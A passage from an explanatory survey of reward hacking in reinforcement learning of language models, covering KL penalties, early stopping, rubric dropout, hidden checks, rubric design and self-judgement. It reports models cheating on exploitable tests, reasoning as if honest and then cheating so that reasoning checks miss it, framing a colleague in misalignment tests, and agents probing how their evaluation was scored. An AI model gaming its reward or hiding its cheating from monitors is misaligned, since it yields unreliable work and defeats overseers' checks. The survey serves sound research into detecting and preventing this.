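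A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, while in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. On HealthBench's own prompts, where the trained policy's answers grew less, the panel's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Adding penalties to the rubric can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the policy earned a secret reward for using the word "silver", and it adopted the word more readily when the researchers banned the letter "v". So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the ban made the real task harder, and the secret reward became the easier way for the policy to raise its score.

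### Penalising distance from the starting model

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is proportional to the KL divergence. If the evaluator is reliable on the starting model's attempts, it should stay reliable on those of a policy kept close to that model. Aouad and colleagues' bound supports this idea and suggests a divergence budget of about log(pM).

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier. At any given divergence, the reference score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small penalty in all their main runs, and the gap between the weak judges' scores and the panel's still grew.

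A penalty on distance has this weakness because a harmful change can be small. If a habit appears in a fraction q of outputs, making it appear in all of them takes a divergence of only log(1/q), provided nothing else changes. In another of Prime Intellect's runs, the secret word was "Tuesday", which appeared in 0.16% of the untrained model's stories about an ancient forest. That figure looks like one story in 640, so the true starting rate is uncertain. At that rate, putting the word in every story would take a divergence of about 6.4, less than best-of-n uses at n = 60,000. After 100 updates, the word was in 47.7% of stories. A penalty strong enough to prevent such a change would also prevent many useful ones.

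The penalty may also make hacking harder to detect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models on programming tasks with deliberately exploitable tests. They used no penalty, a lower penalty and a higher one, and every model learned to cheat in most of these settings. With the higher penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. Someone checking its reasoning for signs of cheating would have missed these cases.

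### Stopping early

If the reference score rises and then falls, the developer can stop training at the peak. Finding that peak requires a signal that the policy isn't training on, such as HealthBench in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. The training judge's own score can't be used to find it, because in all four runs that score was highest at or near the end.

A good outside signal can be expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried one that needs no judge:

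1. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. They calculated how probable the policy found those answers with the rubric in its instructions, and again without it.
3. They tracked the gap between the two, which shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric.

In the weak-judge runs, the gap shrank until partway through training, then levelled off or widened. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. With the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies in the weak medical setting, both occurred at the same update.

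The method finds when the policy stops improving on the rubric. It can't detect faults in the rubric, because the answers it uses as a target were written to fit that rubric. Stopping at the right moment also made little difference to the panel's scores. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score instead lowered the reference score by only 0.45% to 1.81%. Nor can stopping raise the policy above its peak. With the medical rubric in its instructions, the untrained model scored 75% with the panel, about twice the 38% reached by the model trained with the weak judge, which didn't have the rubric in its instructions.

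### Rubric Dropout

Stopping early means giving up further training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make longer training less harmful by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every update. The method scores all attempts in a group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still assesses the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. The rubric doesn't change, unlike in methods that revise the evaluator during training.

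If the dropout rate is 50%, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing in about half the updates. When the criterion does count, however, it has a larger share of the total weight. Before GRPO's rescaling, dropout leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, so any benefit has to come from the randomness it adds. With dropout rate f, the variance added to an attempt's advantage is

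f(1 − f) × (sum of the squared contributions of each criterion)

If an attempt leads its group by 10 points on one criterion, the sum of its squared leads is 100, compared with 10 if it leads by 1 point on each of ten criteria. The reward for a trick that raises one criterion is therefore much noisier than the reward for being better all round, and noise slows learning. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

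They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplying the reference score on prompts from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%. The table gives the average reference score between updates 400 and 600, after the peak:

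| Policy size | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores. It slowed the decline that followed, but the decline was still large. The 8-billion-parameter science policy lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. With 60% dropped, the medical score was slightly worse than the 27.7 without dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to represent good answers.

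Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make random dropping less effective. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, and report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points across all six combinations of field and size.

These comparisons need more repetition, because nearly all the results come from single runs and the one repeated setting varied a lot. For the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, 50% dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the next, and the second score is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The reported 2.8-point gain from dropping similar criteria together also uses the second run. In the first pair of runs, that method scored 25.1 and ordinary dropout scored 26.2. The larger gains in science are more convincing,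 and the 8-billion-parameter policies kept their advantage when training continued for two full passes through the data. But dropout can't add criteria that a rubric is missing, so it doesn't address the rubrics' lack of penalties.

### Hidden checks

A developer can also keep a stricter check out of training and compare its results with the evaluator's. Zhang's larger test suites served this purpose for short Python problems. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a collection of about 750 programming problems built for this comparison, with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and one secure checker. The policy trains on an exploitable checker, and the difference between that checker's score and the secure checker's is a measure of hacking.

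The difference also includes honest mistakes. In one run, much of it came from buggy programs that passed because the exploitable checker had too few tests. Someone has to read a sample of the disagreements, much as Zhang did, to tell honest mistakes from cheating. EleutherAI also plans to test "canaries", easily exploited problems placed among the evaluation tasks to give early warning that a policy has started to cheat.

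Hidden checks detect hacking but don't stop it unless the developer acts on the results, and each such use makes the checks a little weaker. A developer who repeatedly picks the checkpoint with the best hidden score is selecting partly for the check's errors, just as when picking the best of 16 attempts. A developer who adds the check to the reward no longer has a hidden check. The approach also requires a secure check to hide. One may exist for a sorting program, but for medical advice the best available reference is another set of judges.

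### What a policy may learn beyond the task

Reward hacking can do more than make a policy worse at its task, as researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). According to Golechha and colleagues' account, the Anthropic researchers trained models on programming tasks where certain ways of cheating worked, and the models knew about these from their instructions or from extra training documents. The models that learned to cheat also behaved badly in unrelated tests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models on the bad behaviour.

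Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because Claude's weights and Anthropic's training environments are not public. Golechha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, whose weights are public. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat. When the models knew about the cheats only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat and the GPT-OSS models did not.

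The misalignment was much less consistent. When the instructions described the cheats, the four most misaligned runs misbehaved in 4.0 to 6.4% of cases, averaged across several tests. With the documents, the Olmo models averaged between 5.7 and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, which measured whether a model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time.

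Other results make the cause harder to identify. The documents alone made two of the models more misaligned before the models had any chance to cheat, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. The 7-billion-parameter model also drifted towards misalignment in a control run where it could not cheat. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, three models became more misaligned and the fourth, GPT-OSS-120B, became less so. Cheating can affect other behaviour in some models, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on how it learned about the cheats.

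EleutherAI found a similar difference between models when it studied the narrower question of whether learning some exploits leads models to use others. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS-20B still used about 25%, while the Qwen model used fewer than 5%. The researchers had earlier struggled to get Qwen models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning without asking them to. Developers can't assume that a result for one family of models applies to another.

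AI agents can also show interest in a scorer outside such experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

Inoculation prompting, one proposed remedy, accepts that some cheating will happen and tries to stop it from spreading. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with disobedience. Golechha and colleagues tried this too, and a reader commenting on their post pointed out that the instruction to cheat had produced the highest average misalignment, apparently the opposite of Anthropic's result. The reader added that the rates were low and the error bars wide, so the disagreement may not be real.

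*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment, which then appears only in particular contexts. A developer who tests the model only on ordinary prompts could wrongly conclude that the intervention had worked. The developer would also have to test it on prompts that resemble the original training tasks.

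## What the evaluator cannot score

If two attempts always receive the same score, training cannot favour the better one. GRPO gives them equal advantages, and filter-and-imitate keeps both or discards both. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass a task's unit tests, though some make better engineering trade-offs. If a tidy fix and a tangled one both pass, the update does not favour the tidy one.

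In Rad and colleagues' proposed model of GRPO, when several kinds of correct attempt score equally, the kind that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If the policy usually writes tangled fixes before training, tidy ones could disappear even though they score just as well.

An unscored quality can also rise or fall because it tends to go with a high score. Under filter-and-imitate, the average quality of the training data differs from that of the policy's attempts by

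change in average quality = Cov(quality, acceptance) / acceptance rate

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if accepted attempts tend to have more of the quality. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts are tidy and the tests accept 40, including 24 tidy ones. The share of tidy code rises from 50% to 60%, though no test measures tidiness. If only 16 of the accepted attempts were tidy, the share would fall to 40%.

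Training can lack a useful score because the score omits a quality that matters, an evaluator for the task is too expensive, or the policy never produces a correct attempt.

### Qualities left out of the score

During training, a policy loses an unscored quality if losing it raises the score. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy, for instance, scored higher with longer answers that were less concise and less relevant. Adding up the scores for each criterion makes this worse, because a policy that gets the most important decision wrong can make up the points by getting easier ones right.

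*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this trade-off in clinical consultations. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics, most with 20 to 30 criteria. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then judged the coverage of its answers against the HealthBench criteria specific to each conversation, and their appropriateness against HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training. One consensus criterion, for example, is whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

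Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

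The researchers could have predicted much of this before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
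| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

An answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item would therefore gain about six points. A developer can run this kind of test on any rubric, and it requires little beyond the judging itself.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, changes how the criteria combine. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". An answer earns a dimension's weight only if it meets all the requirements and avoids the failure. The reward is still the share of the total weight earned.

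Awarding a dimension only when all its criteria are met reduces the reward for meeting isolated criteria. If a dimension has three independent criteria and the policy meets each of the first two half the time, raising its success on the third by 10 percentage points makes it only 2.5 percentage points more likely to earn the dimension. If it meets each of the first two 90% of the time, the same improvement makes it 8.1 percentage points more likely. The policy therefore gains most from improving on a dimension when it already meets the other criteria most of the time.

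The researchers compared ProRubric with other rewards, including versions with one extra criterion, which asked the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score based on the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
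| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Separate criteria plus the extra criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the extra criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28 lost points without losing coverage, but the policy's answers were still much less appropriate than before training. Points add up across dimensions, so adding material still raises the score. The policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters.

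The researchers blame the loss on adding up the scores, not on the criteria, because grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of it. However, the extra criterion recovered almost as much while the scores were still added up. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues, who had blamed missing criteria for a similar reversal in their comparison without rubrics. Both causes seem to matter, though the extra criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement on those was to be expected.

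Limiting answer length did little for appropriateness, which was only 27.1 with answers 42% shorter. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness to 49.3 but left coverage at 28.4, so the policy had hardly learned anything.

Imitation worked much better than any of the rewards. The researchers fine-tuned the untrained model on a published set of answers, each the best of six according to a rubric, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing the best of six answers optimizes against a rubric much less than 300 updates do. The published answers may also have been better than the policy's own to begin with, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric.

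The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28 when the judge came from the same family as the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.62 vs. 0.65), and it did worst on complex answers. No physician graded the trained policy's answers.

### Tasks that nobody can afford to score

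A missing criterion is at least something a developer can add. Some tasks have no practical evaluator at all. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that this largely determines what AI will learn. He claims that a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to how easily people or programs can check solutions to it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

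- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as accept or reject them.

Some tasks meet these conditions only because people prepared a check in advance, such as an answer key or a test suite. Others take longer to check than to attempt. Wei points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

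Speed matters because the updates in a training run come one after another. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates had waited a day for its scores, the run would have taken 28 years. Developers therefore look for a quicker substitute, which brings back the problem of omitted qualities:

| Task | Main difficulty | Possible substitute | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a drug | Results take years | Laboratory test | Whether patients recover |
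| Writing a novel | Readers disagree | Model judge's rating | What particular readers value |
| Running a year-long project | Each attempt takes a year | Short tasks from the project | Whether early decisions work out |
| Choosing a research question | Its value may emerge much later | Reviewers' scores | Questions that reviewers undervalue |

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to verify, so they are a poor test of the claim. A fairer test would compare tasks that were equally difficult and had received equal effort, and that differed only in how easy they were to check. Laboratories don't spread their effort equally, however. One founder told Barber and Denain that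 laboratories concentrate on what is valuable and quantifiable.

Some evidence also counts against a strict version of the claim. Readers don't agree on what good writing is, yet rubric training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, a benchmark graded by a model judge, from 49.2 to 64.6. An easy check is also not enough if the policy never passes it, as the next part of this section explains. Wei's restriction to solvable tasks makes his prediction hard to disprove, because someone could always say that an unsolved task was not yet solvable. The claim fits the evidence well as a rough guide to where training works best, but no measurements support it as a law of proportion.

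Wei's best example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly has a language model propose changes to a program, scores the results and builds on the best ones. Its users have to supply the scoring program. One task is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. The scoring program would check that all 11 fit inside without overlapping and return the size of the outer hexagon.

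That problem meets all five conditions, and the solution only has to work once. Ordinary training has to produce a policy that succeeds on new tasks, but AlphaEvolve can specialise completely in the problem it was given. The hard part for humans is choosing the problem and turning it into a score. A mathematician can write the scoring program for the hexagon problem in an afternoon, but nobody could write one for "find an interesting new area of geometry".

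Cao and Yang (2026) explain in *Beyond Fixed Representations* why that second request is so much harder. They distinguish a check that is slow or expensive from one that doesn't yet exist. A drug trial may take years, but researchers know in advance what would count as success. When scientists introduced the concept of entropy, much of its value lay in theories and technologies they could not yet describe, so no test written beforehand could have measured that value.

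Cao and Yang also propose a formal condition for a useful new concept. Adding the concept must shorten the combined solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of the concept's definition. It must also let the system solve some tasks that it could not solve before with the same amount of search. A developer could apply this condition to known tasks, but not to tasks that people can state only after they have the concept. DreamCoder, an older system, already turns recurring pieces of code into reusable functions, but people choose its tasks and supply its evaluator.

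Cao and Yang present an argument without an experiment, and they leave open how large the unmeasurable part is. Many new concepts also help with existing problems, and an ordinary evaluator can reward that. The argument applies best to ideas with no early use. For these, they suggest having many AI systems explore ideas that look useless and keep them for a while, as curious scientists do. Someone would still have to decide how long to keep the ideas and which ones to fund.

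### Correct attempts that the policy never produces

Even a perfect evaluator can't reward a correct attempt that the policy never makes, and with pass-or-fail scoring, a group of attempts that all fail produces no update. Rad and colleagues call this a support barrier. In their model, if a policy starts with no chance of success on a task, its chance stays at zero.

A language model rarely has exactly zero chance of producing a particular solution, so the barrier is partly the amount of computation needed to reach it. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, only about 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. The training program would need about 625 groups, or 10,000 attempts, on average to find a success.

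A developer can give partial credit, so that failed attempts receive different scores. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* on programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build machines that sort robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so a model could not have learned solutions from the internet. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

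They tried three ways of scoring its programs:

1. With 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, training made no progress.
2. With a score for the share of tests passed, the policy improved for about 100 updates and then stalled. Under 0.01% of its programs passed every test.
3. With partial credit first and pass-or-fail scoring afterwards, it stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then suddenly improved until it could solve nearly every puzzle.

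Partial credit probably stalled because it also rewards poor solutions. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test where the right answer is "accept". Partial credit got the policy close enough to produce an occasional full solution, and the stricter score then made full solutions more common. This approach depends on tests that separate better failures from worse ones, which is not possible when a mathematics problem is checked only by its final answer.

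Learning from easier tasks is another way past the barrier. Rad and colleagues' model treats each task separately, but a real policy can use what it learns on one task to attempt another. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested this with a small model they trained from scratch on an artificial language.

The task is to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by applying rules. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The model has only 256 tokens to write out its steps, and the usual step-by-step solutions to the harder problems don't fit. To solve those, it needs shortcuts such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Its initial training contained no shortcuts.

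During reinforcement learning, the ordinary solution fitted within the limit for 60% of the problems and was one or two steps too long for the other 40%. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter. Before this training, the model solved none of the 32 test problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although they were harder than any it had trained on.

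The order in which the policy's skills developed helps explain how it learned to solve the harder problems. It first got better at the individual steps, then began to combine them, and then reused the combinations that worked. The easier problems gave it rewards while it was developing the shortcuts it needed for the harder ones. Policies whose initial training rarely showed several reductions in a row never reliably developed shortcuts.

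### Does training add solutions or only make them more common?

These results bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

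Training can have both effects if it improves performance on some problems and neglects others. Here is an example with invented success rates for two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

Training nearly doubles the average for a single attempt, but someone who can afford 256 attempts would do better with the starting model.

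Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes solutions the starting model can already produce more likely. To check that the starting model wasn't just guessing, they read its answers by hand and found that 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved had at least one attempt with correct reasoning. They also found that a model can learn new solutions by imitating a stronger one, because imitation brings in information from outside the loop, which a pass-or-fail score can't do.

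*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the earlier findings. It examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model could solve each one within 64 attempts. These problems were easy, so the result provides little evidence about problems far beyond the starting model's ability.

*MATH-Beyond* (2025) addresses that weakness by using problems that the starting models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved a modest share of them. Models trained to imitate a stronger model solved many more, though their training also differed in other ways.

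The experiments with Manufactoria and the artificial language go against the general form of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. In both, the policy learned to solve problems that its starting model hadn't solved in many attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same when they trained an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it single steps, then trained it with GRPO. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty. Before GRPO, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

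But those circuits were hard because of the length limit. The starting model could already do each step but couldn't fit them all in, so it may have learned to compress a method rather than find a new one. Even so, after training it often produced a solution that it had almost never produced before. The disagreement is partly about whether to call that a new ability.

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer or larger training runs would change their result, and the models they tested are older and smaller than those leading laboratories train today. The evidence best supports the limited conclusion that ordinary pass-or-fail training mostly makes existing solutions more common, but can assemble new ones from skills the policy already has if people provide easier tasks or partial credit. In that case, task difficulty matters as much as the evaluator's accuracy.

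### Do skills carry over to unscored tasks?

If skills learned on scored tasks carried over reliably to other work, developers could train on programming and mathematics and leave the rest unscored. Researchers usually test whether skills carry over by leaving some tasks out of training and scoring the policy on them afterwards. The results show how well the policy does on new tasks that have an evaluator, but they are weaker evidence about work that nobody can score.

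Related skills often carry over on such tests. In 7 of 9 cases, Abdulsalam and colleagues' circuit policy correctly applied a simplification that it had never needed in training but that resembled ones it had learned. Sun and colleagues trained policies to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Policies that had learned to handle a rotating box and a rotating object separately could handle both together. They did poorly, however, when a problem required a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the motion repeats exactly.

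Training can also improve qualities that the evaluator doesn't score. In the artificial language, the reward didn't check whether each step followed the rules, yet GRPO reduced the share of invalid shortcuts. These were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, so GRPO's comparison of attempts within each group discouraged them. Filter-and-imitate produced many more invalid shortcuts because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including steps that broke the rules.

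The closest evidence on qualities that are hard to score comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The researchers trained separate policies in four fields and had a model judge assess their answers with criteria that training had not used. These covered whether an answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user, left out unhelpful material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the average change from the untrained model over three runs:

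| Field | Separate criteria, added up | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The same training method improved unscored qualities in writing and damaged them in medicine. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest that the policy may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. The rubrics also differed between fields, so the difference in results could come from the rubrics, the tasks or both.

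Even the verdict on science depends on how a judge weighs the qualities of an answer. When the judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs because it gave weight to their completeness. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, chose the trained policy's answers in 15 pairs and the untrained model's in 151, and the rest were undecided.

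Results on exam questions were also mixed. After rubric training on science, the 4-billion-parameter policy's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 41.1 to 44.7, though individual runs ranged from 39.4 to 48.0. After rubric training on medicine, its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 62.6.

People who build training tasks don't assume that skills will carry over to other tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. Another interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a researcher recommended choosing tasks that share common skills. These are opinions, but they fit the experiments, in which policies did best on new tasks that resembled their training tasks.

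## Letting the model judge itself or revise its evaluator

People have to write tests, answer keys and rubrics before training starts, and a policy can outgrow or exploit them. A developer could instead have the model judge its own attempts, or have a model rewrite the evaluator during training. Self-judgement can work even when the model doesn't reliably give the right answer, provided it recognises good attempts more reliably than it produces them.

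### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call this advantage the generation-verification gap. If model f produces the attempts and model g judges them, the gap is

gap(f, g) = quality(f reweighted by g) − quality(f)

Quality is the average true score of the attempts. Reweighting multiplies each attempt's probability by a weight based on g's score for it. A simple filter gives accepted attempts a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0. In self-judgement, f and g are the same model.

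Song and colleagues illustrate this with five answers to a question about babysitting wages, three of them correct. The judge accepts two correct answers and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% among all five answers to 66.7% among the accepted ones, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

The next table applies three invented judges to 100 attempts, 60 of them correct:

| Judge | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Accuracy of accepted attempts | Gap | Youden's index |
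|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often spots errors | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 80% | +20 points | 0.50 |
| Can't tell right from wrong | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Finds a common error convincing | 30 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 50% | −10 points | −0.25 |

For a filter like this, the gap follows from Youden's index, J, and the policy's accuracy, a:

gap = a(1 − a) × J / acceptance rate

The gap therefore has the same sign as J. It also shrinks as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, since a policy that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. To allow for this, Song and colleagues also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement.

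They measured both gaps on two sets of mathematics problems, with 128 attempts per problem and one judgement of each. The smallest models had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every way of asking for a judgement. When the judge explained its reasoning and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to pre-train the model, but the absolute gap did not.

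Song and colleagues also had models judge each other. This table gives the gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on grade-school mathematics, when the judge estimated the probability that each attempt was correct:

| Model producing the attempts | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
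| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The 7B model (7 billion parameters) gained 4.7 points when it judged itself and 11.5 when the 72B model judged it. The 72B model gained only 2.4 when it judged itself, and its results got worse when the smallest judge was used. Stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, so a model's skill as a judge has to keep up with its skill at the task.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, although their accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 41.5%. Song and colleagues think the gap is small because a model needs the same fact to check a trivia answer as to give it.

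Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, so sudoku should be ideal for self-judgement. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B had an accuracy of 8.8% and a gap of 17.0 points, but the smaller Qwen-2 models had almost no gap. Song and colleagues suspect that most models can't check sudokus well because they read plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked sudokus.

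### Why the gap closes

When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own accepted attempts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell about as fast in the 72B model as in the 7B one.

The first judge in the invented example shows why this can happen. It accepts 60 attempts, and training teaches the policy to produce only attempts like those. If the judge gives similar attempts the same verdict, it accepts everything in the next round. Accuracy stays at 80%, and the remaining errors are the ones the judge can't detect.

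Song and colleagues found signs of this narrowing. After each round, the model was more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts but less likely to solve it given many. They suggest the model may fail to recognise rare correct answers and settle on common wrong ones.

After the first round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than their gaps predicted, because training had also taught them to put answers in the format the benchmark required. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training would wrongly attribute this extra gain to the models' self-judgement.

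### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can judge its own attempts without a judging prompt if the training program rewards agreement among them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model attempt each problem 32 times. Attempts that gave the most common final answer scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

This evaluator is perfect on some problems and harmful on others. If 12 of the 32 attempts give the correct answer and no other answer is as common, the reward accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one, so J is 1. If ten attempts are correct but 14 share the same wrong answer, the reward rejects all the correct attempts and accepts 14 of the 22 wrong ones, so J is −0.64. If learning on one problem didn't affect any other, training would make the policy give the same answer on every attempt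 at a given problem. Its accuracy would then equal the share of problems on which its most common answer was correct at the start.

At first, the results were surprisingly good. Shafayat and colleagues trained on three sets of competition problems and tested on three others. The policy's average accuracy peaked at about twice the starting model's. With two of the training sets, it matched the peak performance of a policy trained with the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly difficult problems, it reached about 75% of that policy's final performance.

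Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed while the reward jumped. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximizes the reward, because the policy's answers then always match one another. Training for more than two passes through one of the easier sets also caused a collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

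- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with correct answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems. Accuracy on the different test sets peaked at about the same update.
- They took the majority answers from the starting model and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to that of the original method.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse even when they chose the problems by how often the model agreed with itself, which requires no correct answers.

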